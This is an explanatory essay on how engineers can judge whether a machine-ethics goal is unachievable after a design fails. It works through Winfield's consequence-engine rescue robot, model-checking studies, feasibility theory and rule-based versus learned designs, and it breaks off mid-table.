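# Judging Whether a Machine-Ethics Goal Is Unachievable After a Design Has Failed

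## What it means to call a machine-ethics goal unachievable

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. It became a practical matter once engineers began to build machines that act without a human operator and can hurt the people around them, such as driverless cars and robots that help old people at home. The field uses moral philosophy to work out what such a machine ought to do, and computer science to get the machine to do it. When an attempt fails, the engineers may conclude that they built the system badly, that they chose the wrong type of design, or that nobody could have succeeded. Evidence that justifies one of these conclusions may be far too weak to justify another.

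Much of the field's vocabulary comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in a 2006 paper and again, for general readers, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. An example is a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something), as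 normal adult humans do. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. He recommends that research aim for explicit agents, because he considers implicit ones too modest a goal and full ones, at least for now, too ambitious.

### Goal, specification, architecture and implementation

A hypothetical care robot brings medicine to patients on a ward. The goal is for the robot to respect a patient's refusal. This doesn't specify how the robot works, and a goal shouldn't, but it also doesn't define refusal or respect, so nobody can test it yet.

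A specification fills those gaps. The ward might specify that when a patient who is able to decide for herself says no or pushes the cup away, the robot withdraws the cup, waits at least thirty minutes before offering the dose again, and alerts a nurse. It must do this in at least 99% of refusals, with the television on. Another ward could write a different specification for the same goal, perhaps with no second offer.

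Part of a goal tends to be lost when engineers turn it into a specification. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, note that engineers working with written rules can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably one with a single clear interpretation. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, describe a case where this would matter. A care robot reminds an old woman that her favourite television show is starting. She has company and tells it to go away, and it replies "You don't love me anymore" and slinks off. A tester checking only whether the robot left on request would record a success. Anderson and Anderson consider the reply a moral problem because it leads her to expect a loving relationship that the machine cannot provide.

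An architecture is a general type of design, defined by its parts and how they produce a decision. The ward's robot could use rules people write, judgements it learns from examples, or a combination of the two. An implementation is one particular build, with a specific microphone, speech recogniser, and settings for when a mumble counts as a no.

Now suppose that in its first trial the robot offers the cup again, a minute later, to a patient who has turned her face to the wall. The camera may have been pointing too low, which is a fault in the implementation. The design may respond only to words and not to gestures, which is a fault in the architecture that better cameras would not fix. The specification may not have listed turning away as a refusal, in which case the robot did exactly what was specified. Or perhaps no machine can tell a refusal from a bad mood, which even nurses sometimes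 cannot do. The trial record would look much the same in every case.

### Four claims of rising strength

When engineers report that something "can't be done", they may be making any of four claims.

1. **This implementation failed.** The robot on the ward pressed a dose on a patient who had refused it.
2. **This architecture cannot meet the goal.** No robot of this type would do better, however well its engineers built it.
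3. **Present technology cannot meet the goal.** No type of design that anyone could build today would do it.
4. **No system can meet the goal.** Nothing that anyone will ever build would do it.

A single trial can show that the implementation failed, provided there was a specification to measure it against. To show that the architecture cannot meet the goal, engineers have to rule out builds that nobody has made, such as those with better microphones, richer rules or different settings. They cannot test all of these, so they need a reason that applies to every one. Sometimes such a reason is easy to find. For example, a design that takes in only speech will miss a silent refusal whatever microphone it has.

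If a design fails because it lacks a camera, that reason no longer applies once somebody adds one. A claim that present technology cannot meet the goal must therefore also cover rival architectures and combinations of them. The evidence for it is usually a survey of attempts, a known limit on some component that every design needs, or the judgement of people who know the field. The claim that no system can meet the goal also covers machines that nobody has yet imagined. Since those machines cannot be tested, only an argument from logic, mathematics, the laws of nature or the concepts in the goal itself could establish the claim.

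The order of the list assumes that "this architecture cannot meet the goal" refers only to versions that could be built now. Only on that reading is it weaker than "present technology cannot." If it means that the architecture will never work, even with the components of 2060, it neither implies nor follows from the claim that no design can meet the goal with present technology.

Each of these claims also depends on what the machine is required to do. Moor thinks the most serious objection to ethical robots is that computers lack the common-sense knowledge on which much moral judgement depends. But he adds that a robot without it might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. If he is right, "present technology cannot" could be true of a robot that has to understand refusals anywhere, in any words, but false of one that has to understand them only on a single ward.

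### What one success or one failure proves

Let $W(s)$ mean that system $s$ meets the specification. The statement "some system can meet the specification" then has the form $\exists s\, W(s)$, and its denial has the form $\forall s\, \neg W(s)$. One working system would prove the statement, but a failed system $s_1$ establishes only $\neg W(s_1)$, which is consistent with both the statement and its denial. Even a thousand failures would not prove the denial, though they may well change what it is reasonable to expect.

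Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, uses the end of slavery to illustrate that whatever has happened is feasible. Someone who lived among slaveholders might have wondered whether emancipation was feasible, and it then happened. She also discusses a stock example from the philosophy of ability, in which a very good golfer misses an easy putt. Nobody infers from this failure that he is unable to make easy putts.

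However, there is better evidence for the golfer's ability than for that of most prototypes. People trust his ability because they have watched him sink such putts before, and that record more or less settles the question in his favour. A new robot that fails its first trial has no such record, so it remains open whether it can do the task.

Nurses respect refusals every day. Their record shows that the task itself contains no contradiction, but it doesn't show that a machine can do it. Moor asks why a robot couldn't have an equivalent of whatever procedure people use to reach a good ethical decision. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims impossibility, but it isn't a proof that a machine can do the task, because it depends on the assumption that what people do is a procedure of a kind that engineers could copy.

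Claims of reliability, by contrast, can be refuted by a single failure if they cover every occasion, as "This robot respects every refusal" does. Real specifications set a rate instead. Suppose the robot fails in only 1 refusal in 100, as the ward requires, and that the trials are independent. A test of 100 refusals will still contain at least one failure about 63% of the time, so a single wrong offer proves little. Five or more failures would occur in only about 3 in 1,000 such tests, so a team that saw five could reject the claim of 99% reliability after that one test. A test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a robot that fails 3% of the time would get through 100 refusals without a fault in about one test in twenty.

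The phrase "this design does it" causes a lot of confusion because it can mean that every build of the design meets the specification or only that some build does. One bad build refutes the first claim but not the second. Engineers who sell a system are usually committed to something near the first claim, at least for the model they ship, while engineers who ask for more research money need only the second.

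### Hard limits, soft limits and degrees of feasibility

A more exact account of "feasible" comes from political philosophy, where critics routinely dismiss proposals as unrealistic. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) turns the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about into two tests. The first is a yes-or-no test that rules out an outcome if bringing it about would break a hard limit. The second is a comparative test, by which one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tries to bring it about is more likely to succeed, given the soft limits.

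Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes both tests as probabilities. An outcome $O$ is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some available action $A$ gives it any chance at all:

$$\exists A:\ P(O \mid A) > 0$$

Its degree of feasibility is its probability given the best action available:

$$P(O \mid A_{\text{best}})$$

Hard limits include what is impossible logically or under the laws of nature. One of her examples is a theory that requires every citizen to receive more than the average income, which no economy could deliver because not everyone can be above average. The ward would make the same sort of mistake if it required that the robot never press a patient to take a refused dose and also that every patient swallow every dose. Those requirements would conflict as soon as a patient refused, whatever the hardware. Soft limits make success less likely but not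 impossible. They include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's reluctance. For the robot, these might be a small budget or a hospital board that distrusts machines.

Limits on money and skill cannot be classed simply as hard or soft. Lawford-Smith treats the absolute limit of a budget or workforce, after every attempt to beg or borrow more, as a hard limit, but one that may lift with time. Similarly, someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but can enrol in a class tomorrow. The political philosopher David Wiens has objected that the whole distinction is a mistake, since money, technology and motivation are all ultimately finite. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that some limits on money can be hard while many others stay soft, depending on the resources available to a particular agent. The reply seems right, and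 it matters for engineers because two people in a hospital basement may face a hard limit that a large manufacturer could overcome by budgeting for it next year.

Whether a goal counts as unachievable also depends on whether the judgment is relative to current knowledge. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, distinguishes absolute feasibility from feasibility relative to what people know at the time. Space flight was infeasible in the relative sense in the early twentieth century, although the laws of physics permitted it. The claim that present technology cannot achieve a goal is relative in this sense and should be dated, whereas the claim that no system can achieve it asserts a limit that no discovery will remove. A shortage of money or staff supports neither claim, unless nobody could currently remedy it.

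The yes-or-no test is of limited use to an engineer because it rules out so little. Lawford-Smith acknowledges this in her thesis, noting that physics leaves a minute chance that a porcelain plate falling toward a concrete floor will fly sideways and land on a pile of cushions. She sensibly proposes treating such chances as zero for practical purposes, but this means that most of the interesting disagreements are about degree.

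The formula for degree also explains why a failed prototype may change the degree so little. The formula uses the chance of success under the *best* available action, and the engineers tested only the action they took. Suppose they gave the speech-only robot a 5% chance of meeting the specification, a version with a camera 10%, and a hybrid 40%. If the speech-only robot turns out to be hopeless, the best figure is still 40%. But if all three designs depend on the same speech recogniser, and the recogniser was what failed, the hybrid's chance falls too.

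Both tests assume that the agent tries. If the hospital declines to pay for a camera, that is a soft limit on the engineers, but the hospital cannot claim that its own unwillingness makes the goal infeasible for it. A goal can also be achievable even if we should not pursue it. Moor gives the example of a robot that is perfectly competent to decide what someone should eat at her next meal. She may still prefer, with good reason, to decide for herself.

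### Right behaviour and moral agency

"The robot respects the patient's refusal" can describe two different goals. One is for the robot to behave rightly by withdrawing the cup, waiting, and calling the nurse. The other is for it to be a moral agent, something that can deserve praise or blame for what it does. Patients may care about both, but the tests for them have almost nothing in common.

Lawford-Smith illustrates the difference between getting an outcome and getting it for a particular reason with an example from outside robotics. Jonathan is a vegan, and Stephanie can get him to run ten kilometres by threatening to put dairy products in his meals. Her threat makes it feasible that he runs the distance, but it doesn't help if the aim is that he runs for reasons of his own. Similarly, a ward that wants a robot to stop *because it cares about the patient's wishes* has set a much harder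 goal than one that only wants it to stop when a patient refuses, and should make that plain in its specification.

Moor describes two ways to draw what he calls a bright line around full ethical agents. One could argue that only they are ethical agents in any sense, or that no machine can become one. He resists the first argument. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) defends it against him and concludes that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. Charisi and colleagues prefer to treat the capacity for moral agency as a sliding scale, and wonder whether the concept suits machines.

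The care robot has to put the cup back on the tray whether or not it is an agent. Even if Wandmacher is right that it is no more an agent than a thermostat, it may still meet the ward's specification in 99 refusals out of 100. Moor compares it with a chess program, which lacks consciousness but plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well. Nor would a spotless record on the ward show that the robot deserves praise. The roboticist Alan Winfield also separates performance from moral agency. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he sees a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents but still expects a great deal of good from explicit ones.

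### Two ways to be wrong

Engineers who misjudge feasibility can give up on a goal they could have reached, or persist with one they cannot reach. The harm from giving up is hard to see because it consists of benefits that never arrive. Moor's example is disaster relief. He considers the human response to Hurricane Katrina dangerously incompetent, and thinks a machine able to track supplies and needs across a city might one day decide more competently and fairly whom to help first. If engineers wrongly declared such a system impossible after one bad prototype, people in the next flood would go without the water it would have sent them. The loss on the ward is smaller and more ordinary. The hospital drops the work on refusals and buys a robot that simply repeats its offer until tired patients swallow tablets they did not want.

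Continuing to pursue a goal after a design has failed costs money every year. The money for a fifth redesign of the care robot might have paid for a night nurse, who already knows what it means when a patient turns to the wall. Hamlin notes that research into something out of reach today may be worthwhile, but it uses up resources that other good projects needed. Trials on real patients also do harm, because each failed version presses medicine on someone who has said no.

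Lawford-Smith says that people should not rule out a really good outcome unless they are fairly sure it is unrealisable. Such an outcome can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely, but an outcome with no chance is never worth pursuing. When an outcome is possible, the choice depends on how good it would be, how likely it is and what the attempt puts at risk.

The two errors tend to come from misusing the four claims in opposite ways. A team gives up too early when it takes "this implementation failed" to mean "no system can", and persists too long when it concludes only "this implementation failed" from every failure. The second habit is very easy to keep because "some system can" is an existence claim, and no failure proves that the next build won't work.

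## What one failed prototype shows: the robot that could not choose whom to save

In 2014, a small wheeled robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory kept another robot out of a hole on every run. When its makers gave it two robots to protect, both of those robots drove into the hole in 14 of 33 runs. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) rightly present the machine as a proof of principle. Its failure was also unusually instructive, because the team described the design in enough detail for others to work out what went wrong, and later studies returned to it.

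### The consequence engine

The robot has an ordinary controller that drives it to a destination and around obstacles. Alongside the controller runs a simulator of the robot and its surroundings, which the team calls a consequence engine. The engine repeats the same steps over and over:

1. It starts from the current position and heading of every robot in the arena.
2. It simulates one possible next action, along with what the other robots are likely to do in the meantime, and repeats this for every other action.
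3. It scores how dangerous each simulated outcome is, both for the robot and for any human nearby.
4. A rule ranks the actions by their scores, and the controller follows the ranking.

In the team's worked example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) scores four possible actions from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
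|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

The rule that chooses between them is short. In paraphrase:

```
IF the human is in equal danger whatever the robot does
THEN choose an action that is safe for the robot
ELSE choose the action that leaves the human in least danger
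```

Here the human's score differs between rows, so the last line applies. The robot turns right and bumps into her, because a collision is better for her than a fall. The rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. Winfield asked a philosopher, Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whether this made the robot ethical. She thought he could claim that it takes account of one kind of moral consideration, an action's consequences, without claiming that it can choose the right action all things considered.

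The robot the team built worked less neatly than the table suggests. It chose among about 30 moves, each to a point on a grid around the hole, and scored them by adding up "pulls". One pull drew the robot towards its own destination. A stronger pull, active only when the simulation predicted danger, drew it towards whichever robot was at risk.

The number 30 came from the computing budget. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, the engine had half a second per cycle, and the team wanted it to look ten seconds ahead:

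$$\frac{600 \times 0.5\ \text{s}}{10\ \text{s per action}} = 30\ \text{actions}$$

Even this simulation was too demanding for the robot's own processor, so a laptop connected over WiFi ran it. Overhead cameras supplied the robots' positions, and the program already contained the hole's position.

### Three trials

The experiment used robots in place of people and a 60 cm square on the arena floor in place of a hole. The paper calls the rescuer robot A, after Asimov, and the stand-ins for people H and H2. The stand-ins could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, so A could save one only by getting in front of it and making it swerve.

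In the first trial A ran alone, and the direct route to its destination went through the hole. It drove around the hole every time. In the second trial H headed for the hole, and A left its route, blocked H and then carried on to its destination. In a typical run A detected the danger after 4.0 seconds and reached H at 5.6 seconds. A rescued H every time, but the paper does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot tell how reliable the rescues were.

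In the blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) recalls feeling that the team needed something more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added H2, a second stand-in, and placed both stand-ins the same distance from the hole so that A would notice them at about the same time. In 33 runs, A saved both robots 3 times, one of them 16 times, and neither 14 times.

Fourteen failures in 33 is 42%, but another 33 runs would probably give a different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which collects all the true failure rates that fit reasonably well with the observed result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs it is

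$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 14/33$, $n = 33$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 59%.

That range describes further runs of the same program, on the same robots, in the same arena, with H and H2 starting from the same carefully balanced positions. It also assumes the runs are independent, which might not be true if a battery was draining. It does not estimate how often A would fail in general when two robots are in danger. If H2 had set off a few seconds later, A would probably have dealt with H first, and the failure rate might have been far lower. The range also has almost no bearing on people, who mostly look where they are going and can hear a warning.

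### Why 14 runs saved nobody

The paper follows one of the failed runs second by second. The engine detects danger to both stand-ins at 5.7 seconds. At 7.6 seconds A has still not settled on either of them, and by 10.5 seconds it is too late to save either. A then turns round and drives to its own destination. The engine had time for nine or ten cycles between 5.7 and 10.5 seconds. In the trial with one stand-in, A needed only 1.6 seconds. The distances in that trial were different, but Winfield, who studied the videos, thinks there was clearly time to save one robot.

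To see where the time went, suppose the danger scores from the worked example apply. If A heads for H, H gets a 4 and H2 a 10. If A heads for H2, the scores are reversed, so both moves total 14. The written rule refers only to "the human", in the singular, and has no way to break a tie between two, so a very small difference in position decides which way A turns.

Half a second later the engine runagain from the new positions, with no record of its last choice, and another small difference can send A back the other way. Winfield calls this dithering. Each reversal uses up time, but the engine's predictions leave out the lost time because it simulates every move as if A were going to complete it.

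Luck accounts for many of the 19 runs in which A saved at least one robot. No two runs started in quite the same way, and sometimes the engine detected danger to one robot a cycle before it detected danger to the other. This gave A a half-second head start toward the first robot, which could be enough to save it. A then faced the same situation as in the second trial, and three times it reached the other robot as well.

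The blog post describes A as starting towards one robot and then switching to the other, while the paper describes it as trying to rescue both at the same time. These could be two different faults. Since the build added its pulls together, a point between H and H2 might have scored higher than a point in front of either, and A would then have headed steadily for a place where it could save neither. A memory of past choices would fix the switching but not the second fault. The published results do not show how many of the 14 failures were of each type.

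The team could not simply have removed the constant re-deciding, because the half-second refresh that made A dither between two robots also let it reliably reach one. The engine predicts that H will travel in a straight line at its present speed, which is never quite true, and Winfield and colleagues credit the refresh with correcting the error as A gets closer.

The researchers deliberately left out a rule for ties because they wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma and thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. The ethical argument is reasonable if the two people in danger differ in some way that could matter morally, but it is less convincing for two identical robots. Picking one at random and sticking with it would have favoured neither, and would probably have saved at least one of them on nearly every run. A reader of Winfield's post pointed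 out that a robot in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* does this when it finds two options equally bad. Leaving the rule out was still a good choice for an experiment, since nobody would have seen the robot dither if it had chosen at random.

A later version of the robot suggests that the problem may not be simple to fix. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the design to humanoid NAO robots, which switched to the best-scoring action only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2. This margin was meant to prevent needless changes of course. Their published tests used one stand-in, and the robot protected it.

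*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) then reports trials of the same code with two stand-ins. In three of five trials, the robot set off towards one stand-in and then switched to the other. If the margin was still in the code, it did not prevent the switching. A margin also cannot settle an exact tie, because neither option is ahead.

In the same paper, Winfield attributes the dithering only "in part" to the robot's constant re-evaluation. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) says without that qualification that re-deciding every half second explains it. The earlier, qualified wording fits the evidence better.

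Switching did not necessarily mean that anyone fell in. In a video caption in *Could we make a moral machine?*, Winfield (2016) writes that the "indecisive" humanoid robot can save both stand-ins. One likely reason is that it was fast enough to change direction a few times and still arrive in time. In the 2017 tests, the humanoid rescuer could walk more than two and a half times as fast as its stand-in, whereas the wheeled A was less than one and a half times as fast as H.

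### Finding the faulty assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in 1906. He argued that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments and conditions. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of the hypothesis and these assumptions is false, but not which.

The same holds for a prototype. Let $D$ be the assumption that this type of design can save at least one robot, and let $B_1, \dots, B_n$ be everything else that has to be right, such as the camera data, the forecasts, the scores and the code. If all of these together imply a rescue, and no rescue happens, then logic gives only

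$$\neg D \lor \neg B_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg B_n$$

A team that concludes $\neg D$ from a failed run needs a reason for picking it over the other items on this list.

Engineers are better placed than most scientists to find the item at fault. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from symptoms, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine its wheels one by one. A robot is more like the watch, because its makers can log what each part received and produced, and can replace one part without changing the others.

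It makes sense to check the specification first, since no repair will help if its wording requires something impossible. The check can then follow the data through the machine, because errors in the position data will cause errors in the forecasts, and therefore in the scores. The table applies this order to the wheeled robot.

| Part | Question | Repair that would test it | The 2014 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
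| Specification | Could any robot with this speed and starting point do what the wording requires? | Reword the requirement, or start the stand-ins further from the hole | Saving one was possible; saving both took luck |
| Sensing | Did the robot have the right positions? | Supply positions from an outside camera | The team already did this |
| Prediction | Did the others move as the simulation forecast? | Replay their recorded paths in place of the forecasts | Small errors, which the refresh corrected |
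| Evaluation | Do the scores rank outcomes as the specification does? | Give H slightly more weight than H2 | The two rescues scored about the same |
| Action selection | Does the robot carry out a choice once it has made one? | Hold each choice until the rescue succeeds or becomes impossible | It chose afresh every half second |
| Computing budget | Would more simulation change the choice? | Use a faster computer, or slow all the robots down | More speed would not break a tie |

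The specification for the 2014 robot is hard to pin down because the paper sets no pass mark. The robot failed 14 times if it had to save at least one stand-in, and 30 times if it had to save both. Some of those 30 failures may have been unavoidable for any robot that moved at A's speed.

A fault in prediction would look different from dithering. Winfield describes another experiment in the 2018 paper, in which two robots, each with its own consequence engine, approached each other head-on. They passed without trouble in four runs out of five. In the other run, each forecast that the other would go straight on, so both turned the same way at the same moment and briefly blocked each other, as people do on pavements, before getting past. The problem was wrong forecasts, not a tie between two victims, so the repair to try would be a better model of the other robot.

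More computing power would probably not have helped A and could even have made things worse, though engineers may be most tempted to blame a lack of it because a faster machine is easy to buy. Winfield and colleagues say that A's lucky rescues happened partly because the engine ran only twice a second, which gave A time to commit to the robot it had detected first. An engine running ten times a second would have had more opportunities to reverse that choice.

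Each repair needs its own set of runs, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the team had made A hold its choices and had then seen no failures in 33 runs. The Wilson interval for that result goes up to about 10%, far below the 27% at which the original interval starts, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It would show that holding a choice is enough to fix the problem in this arena, though a coin toss for ties might have worked too. A failed repair is harder to interpret, because it may have fixed one of two faults that are each enough to ruin a run.

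Nobody has published such a comparison for the wheeled robot. The 33 runs are still enough to show that this implementation fails any specification that requires one rescue in, say, 95% of such dilemmas. But they give no good reason to think that the architecture cannot meet such a specification. The most likely faults are in the scoring and the choice of action, and the architecture allows a different rule for either.

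### What a model checker could and could not prove

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. This can answer questions that 33 trials cannot, but it needs a world with a finite number of states. So they rewrote the consequence engine in a form the checker could handle and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid.

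The hole is the central square. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its destination. It could not confirm that no human ever falls into the hole, because in some positions the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to fall. A robot that moves in a straight line to save her will fall in first.

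The researchers then tried a more careful statement: if a human is in danger, and the robot has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in. With the symbol $\Box$ for "always", this is

$$\Box\big[(\text{danger}(h) \land \text{path}(h)) \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\text{fallen}(h)\big]$$

The checker verified it for each of the two humans. Strictly, each term refers to what the robot *believes*. The program supplies correct beliefs on the grid, but a real robot could wrongly believe that a path was clear.

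A goal can be unachievable as worded but achievable once restated. No design can meet the requirement "No human ever falls in", because the robot would have to rescue people from every position, even when a person is one step from the edge and the robot is on the far side. A team that wrote this requirement into its specification, watched the robot fail and gave up on rescue robots would have abandoned a reasonable goal because it was badly worded.

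But the robot meets the restated requirement in every run and still loses somebody in most of them, because the requirement covers only the humans it can reach. In the same study, Dennis and colleagues used a second tool, which calculates probabilities, and found that the first human never falls in and that the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. Anyone who adds a condition to a specification should also report how often the condition holds.

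The robot is out of reach partly because of its own first move. It always goes to the far corner, because that is the safe square closest to its destination and nobody is yet in danger. From there the hole blocks the way to the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the engine evaluates one action at a time and cannot detect that a harmless move now may leave the robot with only bad options later. They also say that the results would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares. The figure of 0.71875 therefore applies to this program, and a different program on the same grid might do better.

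It also differs greatly from the results of the physical trials, mainly because the grid is much cruder. The robot on the grid can get anywhere in one step, while A had to cover the distance in time. The humans on the grid move or stay put with equal probability, whereas H and H2 drove steadily towards the hole and varied a little in when and where they started.

The two headline figures measure different things. The 42% failure rate in the arena is the share of trials in which both stand-ins fell in, which never happens on the grid. If we count individuals instead, the wheeled robot lost 44 of 66 stand-ins (67%), while the grid robot loses about 36% of its humans.

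The robot on the grid also never had to choose between two people it could reach, which was the dilemma that defeated A. Whenever both humans moved at once, the second was already behind the hole. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this was an accident of the set-up. Their proof therefore does not show that the new program would avoid dithering.

For their last test, they took the engine out of the grid and gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in one. The checker went through all 65,536 cases and proved that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action does so too. The proof covers the step from predicted outcomes to permitted actions, but not whether the predictions are accurate. It also applies to the rewritten engine, which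 ranked outcomes by strict priority, and not to the code with the pulls that ran in the arena.

### How Winfield changed his mind

Before he built his robot, Winfield believed that nobody could build one that followed Asimov's three laws. *Robot ethics and bad workmen* (Loughlin, 2011), an editorial in a robotics journal, agrees with him that implementing the laws will be impossible "for the foreseeable future". Six years later, Vanderelst and Winfield had a humanoid robot that obeyed orders, protected itself and protected a second robot standing in for a human, in the order of priority that the laws require. It did so only in a small arena with two tables and the second robot, which is far from what Asimov had in mind.

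Winfield says in his 2025 talk that he thought an ethical robot was impossible until 2014, but he had already reported changing his mind in November 2013. In *Ethical robots*, published on Robohub that month, he recalls writing two years earlier that robots cannot be ethical, and says he has since "completely changed my mind". He describes the change as slow and thanks Michael Fisher, later a co-author of the model-checking study, for arguing with him until he took the idea seriously.

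If the 2013 account is right, he changed his mind before he had a working prototype. According to the talk, he began to think about very simple ethical acts, such as stopping someone who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement, and saw that they mainly require the ability to predict what will happen next. He then realised that the simulators roboticists routinely use to test their programs could make those predictions, and that the remaining step was to put one inside the robot. He had believed the goal was impossible because he had overlooked this tool.

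He had also made the goal smaller. His book's claim was about robots being ethical, but in 2013 he proposed one that would be "at least minimally ethical", which he expected would not satisfy a moral philosopher. The success in the arena does not refute the book's claim if "ethical" in the book meant something closer to the way people are ethical. In 2025 he said there were still no ethical robots in the real world, though by then he also doubted whether anyone should build them.

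## How rule-based, learned and hybrid designs work and how they compare

Winfield and his colleagues wrote their robots' moral rules by hand. If a rule-based robot keeps failing, its makers can repair it or switch to a learned or hybrid design. Before concluding that the goal is unachievable, engineers need to know what the other types can do and whether anyone has compared all three on equal terms.

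*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) traces the three-way division to a 2005 proposal by Allen and colleagues. Rule-based designs are usually called "top-down" and learned designs "bottom-up", but Winfield's 2025 talk swaps these labels. The label "hybrid" can also mislead. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a system that combines several ethical theories. People wrote all of these theories as logical formulas, so HERA is a rule-based design despite its name.

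### Rule-based designs

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech built the ethical governor for autonomous weapons. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the field generally credits it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. It handles a proposed attack in four steps:

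1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into logical statements, such as "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks these statements against every active prohibition from the laws of war and the mission's own rules. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether at least one order requires the attack. If none does, it blocks the attack.
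4. It searches for the weapon and release position that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If even the best combination would do too much damage for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

In one of the team's simulations, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the attack stops at step 2. In another, an enemy convoy sits between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the strike because the rules allow a little collateral damage for that target.

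Both decisions depend on the statements from step 1 being correct and complete. If the map omits the cemetery, the prohibition never applies and the attack may go ahead. Arkin's team call it a "major assumption" that a robot can identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supply this information in advance. The simulations show that the rules work when the facts are correct, but not that a drone could obtain those facts. Nallur also doubts step 4, and thinks no known governor could judge whether harm is proportionate. The governor gets its answer from a table of hypothetical values.

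A veto is little help when every available action breaks a rule. The ETHAN agent, which Dennis and colleagues built in 2016, handles such cases by ranking the plans it receives from a planning program. Each plan is labelled with the principles it would break, and a written policy for the situation determines the order. The case study used uncrewed aircraft. Suppose an engine fails and the planner offers one landing that breaks the Rules of the Air and another that risks hitting people. If the policy treats hitting people as worse, ETHAN chooses the landing that breaks the Rules of the Air.

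Let $V(p)$ be the set of principles that plan $p$ breaks, and let $V(q) \prec_c V(p)$ mean that breaking the first set is less bad than breaking the second in context $c$. ETHAN should then satisfy

$$\text{selected}(p) \rightarrow \neg\exists q\ \big[V(q) \prec_c V(p)\big]$$

where $q$ ranges over the available plans. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to verify that the agent follows its policy in this way.

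Nallur objects that the method assumes one foreseen context and one applicable plan. The objection about plans seems mistaken, since there would be no reason to rank plans if only one applied. The objection about contexts is fair, because somebody has to write the policy for each context. The proof also assumes the labels are correct. If the planner labels a crowded road as empty, ETHAN may choose to land on it without violating the property above.

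Rule-based designs typically fail on a fact or situation that their designers left out. Nallur treats this as a fundamental problem, because a designer has to choose the rules in advance and an autonomous machine will meet cases the designer never imagined. A default rule can formally cover those cases. The ward's care robot, for example, could follow the rule "If nothing else applies, withdraw the cup and call a nurse", which is usually harmless. An aircraft with a dead engine has no such default. Whether unforeseen cases make a rule-based design unworkable therefore depends on what the specification requires in those cases.

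### Learned designs

Anderson and Anderson's GenEth (2014) learns a principle from the verdicts of professional ethicists. People first list the features that matter, such as privacy and patient safety, and score each possible action on them. The program calculates the differences in scores between every pair of actions, then searches for inequalities on these differences that reproduce the ethicists' choices.

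In an invented example, a patient has been in a locked bathroom for twenty minutes and does not answer. The robot can unlock the door now or wait another ten minutes. A higher score means a worse action.

| Feature | Unlock now | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 4 | 1 | 3 |
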